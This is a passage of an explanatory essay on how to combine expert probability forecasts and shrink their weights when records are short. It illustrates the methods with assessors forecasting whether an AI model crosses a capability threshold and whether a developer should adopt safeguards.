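The "either alarm" synthesis gives a probability of 1 − 0.98 × 0.70, or about 0.31. This is right if each assessor is forecasting a different way of crossing the threshold, such as attacks on browsers and attacks on operating systems, and the two are independent. If both are forecasting the same event, the result is too high. For example, if ten assessors each gave the same event a probability of 0.02, the synthesis would give 0.18.

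Of the two rows for separate evidence, the one with the lower prior has the higher forecast. This is because an assessor who started at 0.05 needed stronger evidence to reach 0.30 than one who started at 0.10, while the other assessor needed weaker evidence to get down to 0.02.

Wrongly leaving out safeguards can be much worse than wrongly adding them. If 0.086 is the right probability, unnecessary safeguards waste an expected 0.14 units. If 0.31 is right, leaving them out wastes 2.1. A decision maker unsure which figure is right should therefore use safeguards even if the higher one has only a 7% chance of being right. The sizes of the losses matter as much as the rule does. If a crossing would cause a loss of 20, the cut-off falls to 0.05 and only the last row's probability is too low to justify safeguards. If the loss would be 5, only the "either alarm" synthesis gives a probability high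 enough to justify them.

### How far a dozen results should move the weights

The linear pool supports safeguards if Assessor 2's weight is at least 0.29. The decision maker therefore only has to judge whether the record justifies a lower weight, which is easier than estimating the weight itself.

Taken at face value, the record does justify it. If the assessors gave the same two forecasts every time, as the last row of the table assumes, twelve non-crossings are 57 times as probable under Assessor 1's forecasts as under Assessor 2's. But the twelve models are related, so they don't provide twelve independent tests. In a more flexible version of their method, Oelrich and colleagues let the decision maker choose how strongly past scores affect the weights, from not at all (equal weights) to so strongly that the best assessor gets all the weight. In this example, the decision changes once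 the twelve results count for as much as 2.7 independent ones. People who know the models can sensibly debate whether the results count for that much.

Another approach is to fit the weights but penalise them for being unequal. Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2020), in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, choose the weights that minimise

−Σₜ ln(Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ(yₜ)) − λ Σᵢ ln wᵢ,

where fᵢ(yₜ) is the probability that assessor i gave to past result t. The first term is the pool's total logarithmic score. The second grows as any weight approaches zero, and λ sets how much it counts. They show that the answer is also the most probable set of weights for a Bayesian whose prior favours equality. A λ of 2 works like two imaginary past cases for each assessor in which only that assessor was right. With the twelve non-crossings, the results are:

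| λ | Weight on Assessor 2 | Probability of a crossing | Safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | No |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | No |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.105 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.16 | Yes |

The twelve results can't settle the value of λ, so the decision maker has to choose it by judgment.

Diebold and colleagues compared ways of weighting forecasters in simulations with twenty forecasters and twenty past results. When all the forecasters were equally good, freely fitted weights had an average logarithmic score of 1.31, against 1.15 for equal weights (lower is better). When half of them had much noisier information, fitted weights scored 1.29 and equal weights 1.64, and penalizing squared departures from equal weights lowered the fitted weights' score to 1.19. However, they chose the strength of that penalty with hindsight and say forecasters could almost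 certainly not match the result in practice. On real forecasts of eurozone inflation, fitted weights scored 1.88 without any extra penalty and 1.86 or 1.87 with one, compared with 1.98 for the simple average. Short records can therefore be useful, but each inflation result was a value on a scale, which gave more information than one more case of an AI capability threshold not being crossed would.

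An error in the weight changes the combined forecast by that error times the gap between the two forecasts. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) uses this to explain why estimated weights often do worse than equal ones. Here the gap is 0.28, so an error of 0.2 in the weight can move the forecast from 0.16 almost to the cut-off. Errors in estimated weights change the forecast most when the assessors disagree, which is also when the decision is most likely to depend on the weights.

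The same caution applies to estimating how much the assessors' evidence overlaps. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* replaces the separate correlation for each pair of experts with one common figure, so ten assessors require one estimate instead of 45. The heuristic beat other methods on economic and experimental forecasts with short records. Outcome-dependent weights need even more data, and Matano and Irie got mixed results with ten past outcomes, so there is little reason to fit such weights when few forecasts have been resolved.

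### Weighting forecasts by their value for the decision

So far the costs have entered only after the decision maker has combined the forecasts. Tallman and West (2022), in *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis*, bring them into the weights. The method named in their title starts by working out which decision each assessor's forecast would lead to if the decision maker used it alone. It then gives more weight to forecasts whose decisions should turn out well. The combined forecast is proportional to

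Σᵢ πᵢ exp(τsᵢ(y, xᵢ)) fᵢ(y),

where xᵢ is the decision that follows from assessor i's forecast and sᵢ(y, xᵢ) is a score for how good that decision would be if the outcome were y. The initial weights πᵢ reflect past performance, and one of the terms is a baseline distribution. If τ is zero, the result is an ordinary linear pool.

The decision maker sets τ indirectly, by calculating the expected score under the initial pool and choosing a slightly higher target. The formula then gives the distribution that reaches this target while staying as close as possible to the initial pool, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

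In the example, the developer would use no safeguards under Assessor 1's forecast of 0.02, with a loss of 10 if the model crosses and 0 otherwise. Under Assessor 2's forecast of 0.30, the developer would use safeguards, with a loss of 1 either way. With equal initial weights and no baseline, the expected loss is 0.6. Setting a target 10% below that lowers the probability of a crossing from 0.16 to 0.15. Setting the target at half the expected loss lowers the probability to 0.09, and the developer goes without safeguards. This is close to wishful thinking, because the formula shifts weight towards Assessor 1 on the grounds that their forecast implies a lower expected loss.

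The answer also depends on how the decision maker describes the costs. Suppose the score is regret, which is how much more a decision costs than the best one in hindsight. Going without safeguards then has a regret of 9 if the model crosses, and paying for them has a regret of 1 if it doesn't. In ordinary decision analysis, replacing cost with regret never changes the best choice. But here, a target of half the expected regret raises the probability to 0.18, so the developer pays for the safeguards.

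Chernis, Koop and colleagues (2024) warn in *Decision Synthesis in Monetary Policy* that overambitious targets can give unreasonable results, and they recommend aiming for small improvements. Tallman and West stress that the combined distribution is not a traditional predictive distribution, so a safety panel that used the method should not publish the result as its probability of a crossing.

The method is attractive mainly because it can distinguish between forecasters with equally good records whose forecasts lead to better or worse decisions. It can also handle several goals at once, such as controlling inflation while avoiding sudden changes in interest rates. On one simulated dataset with ten past observations, *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis* reports a loss of 0.47, compared with 0.58 for equal weights and 1.21 for Bayesian model averaging. The paper's test on real investments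 used far more data, with 2,195 earlier trading days. Chernis and colleagues used quarterly data going back to 1973. They could compare the recommended interest rates with the actual ones, but could not show which would have worked better.

A record with no crossings is especially unsuitable for learning from past decisions. Over the twelve earlier models, following Assessor 2 would have led to a loss of 12 units and following Assessor 1 to no loss, so any method that rewards low losses would steer decisions away from safeguards. This includes linear pools with weights chosen to minimise past losses. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) describes this approach for managing stock. Until some crossings have occurred, it is safer to make an ordinary forecast and apply the losses afterwards.

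### A procedure for short records

A decision maker with only a dozen resolved forecasts can still make a forecast that others can check, but most of the work comes before the assessors' reports arrive.

1. Fix the quantity and the rule for resolving it. The question should specify the model, the scaffolding, the safeguards and the date, and name the person who will rule on a disputed result. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires a well-defined question even in its quickest methods for collecting expert judgments.

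2. Collect whole distributions. Twelve non-crossings barely show who would forecast a crossing well, but twelve scores show who was surprised and in which direction. Assessors should also be able to decline. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of flame retardants, experts complained that they could choose "very low confidence" but not "I don't know".

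3. Write down the synthesis function before seeing the reports. For two assessors and a crossing, this takes four probabilities. Suppose the decision maker would be certain of a crossing if both assessors were, would rule it out if neither named one, and would say 0.5 if only Assessor 1 did. Reports of 0.02 and 0.30 then justify safeguards if the probability when only Assessor 2 names a crossing is at least 0.30. Someone who wanted to avoid a delay could easily settle on 0.25 after seeing the reports. Koessler and colleagues raise a similar worry about risk thresholds, which may give companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

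4. Shrink the weights towards equality. The decision maker should choose λ, or the number of independent results that the record is worth, at the same time as the synthesis function. Reasons for trusting one assessor more, such as experience of building exploits, also belong in writing at this stage.

5. Include a baseline distribution. Chernis and colleagues give theirs a fixed weight of 0.1. Diebold and colleagues add an imaginary forecaster who gives every band the same probability, so that no outcome has a probability of zero as long as this forecaster has some weight. The baseline can decide the matter by itself. If both assessors say 0.05 and the baseline has a weight of 0.1, the developer will pay for safeguards whenever the baseline puts a crossing above 0.55.

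6. Score every case as it resolves. The record should cover each assessor, the combined forecast and a plain average, so that the decision maker can see whether the extra work is improving anything. Cases that the evaluators later retest need new scores.

7. Report how the decision changes under other rules. With equal weights of 0.45 on the assessors, and a baseline that has a weight of 0.1 and gives a crossing a probability of 0.1, the forecast is 0.154 and the developer should act. The report should add that an equal logarithmic pool gives the opposite answer, and explain why the decision maker rejected it.

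Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to inform decisions, but not as the only basis for them. That seems right for a forecast based on so little data. A developer can reasonably use the forecast to decide when to start preparing safeguards, but should give more weight to the evaluation itself when deciding whether to release the model.

### Whether to pool at all

A panel could also publish the forecasts separately instead of combining them. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, argues that large differences between experts may reflect different schools of thought, and that it may be best to analyse separately how each view affects the assessment. The flame-retardant study adds that experts' opinions often vary more than consensus documents suggest.

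The pooled forecast of 0.16 does not show that the assessors disagree, which is information the developer could use. Suppose one of the two assessors is right, and each is equally likely to be. If the developer could find out which before deciding, it would pay for safeguards only if Assessor 2 was right, and its expected cost would fall from 1 to 0.6. It should therefore be willing to spend up to 0.4 units on another test that would settle the disagreement. If both assessors had forecast 0.16, the pooled forecast would be the same, but there would be no disagreement to settle.

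Separate forecasts also help people who face different losses. A government that would lose 100 units from a crossing, and could prevent it by giving up 1, should act at any probability above 0.01. Both assessors' forecasts are above that, so the government doesn't need to pool them.

Someone still has to decide when the forecasts fall on both sides of the cut-off. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives the example of a governor who must choose whether to evacuate Miami when three weather models put the chance of a direct hit at 10%, 25% and 70%. Even if the governor refuses to name a combined probability, they will either order the evacuation or not, and each choice makes sense only for some probabilities. Without a stated rule, the governor can rely on whichever model supports the more convenient choice, and nobody can later check whether the method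 worked well. Publishing the separate forecasts alongside the combined one takes almost no effort and avoids most of the objections to pooling.
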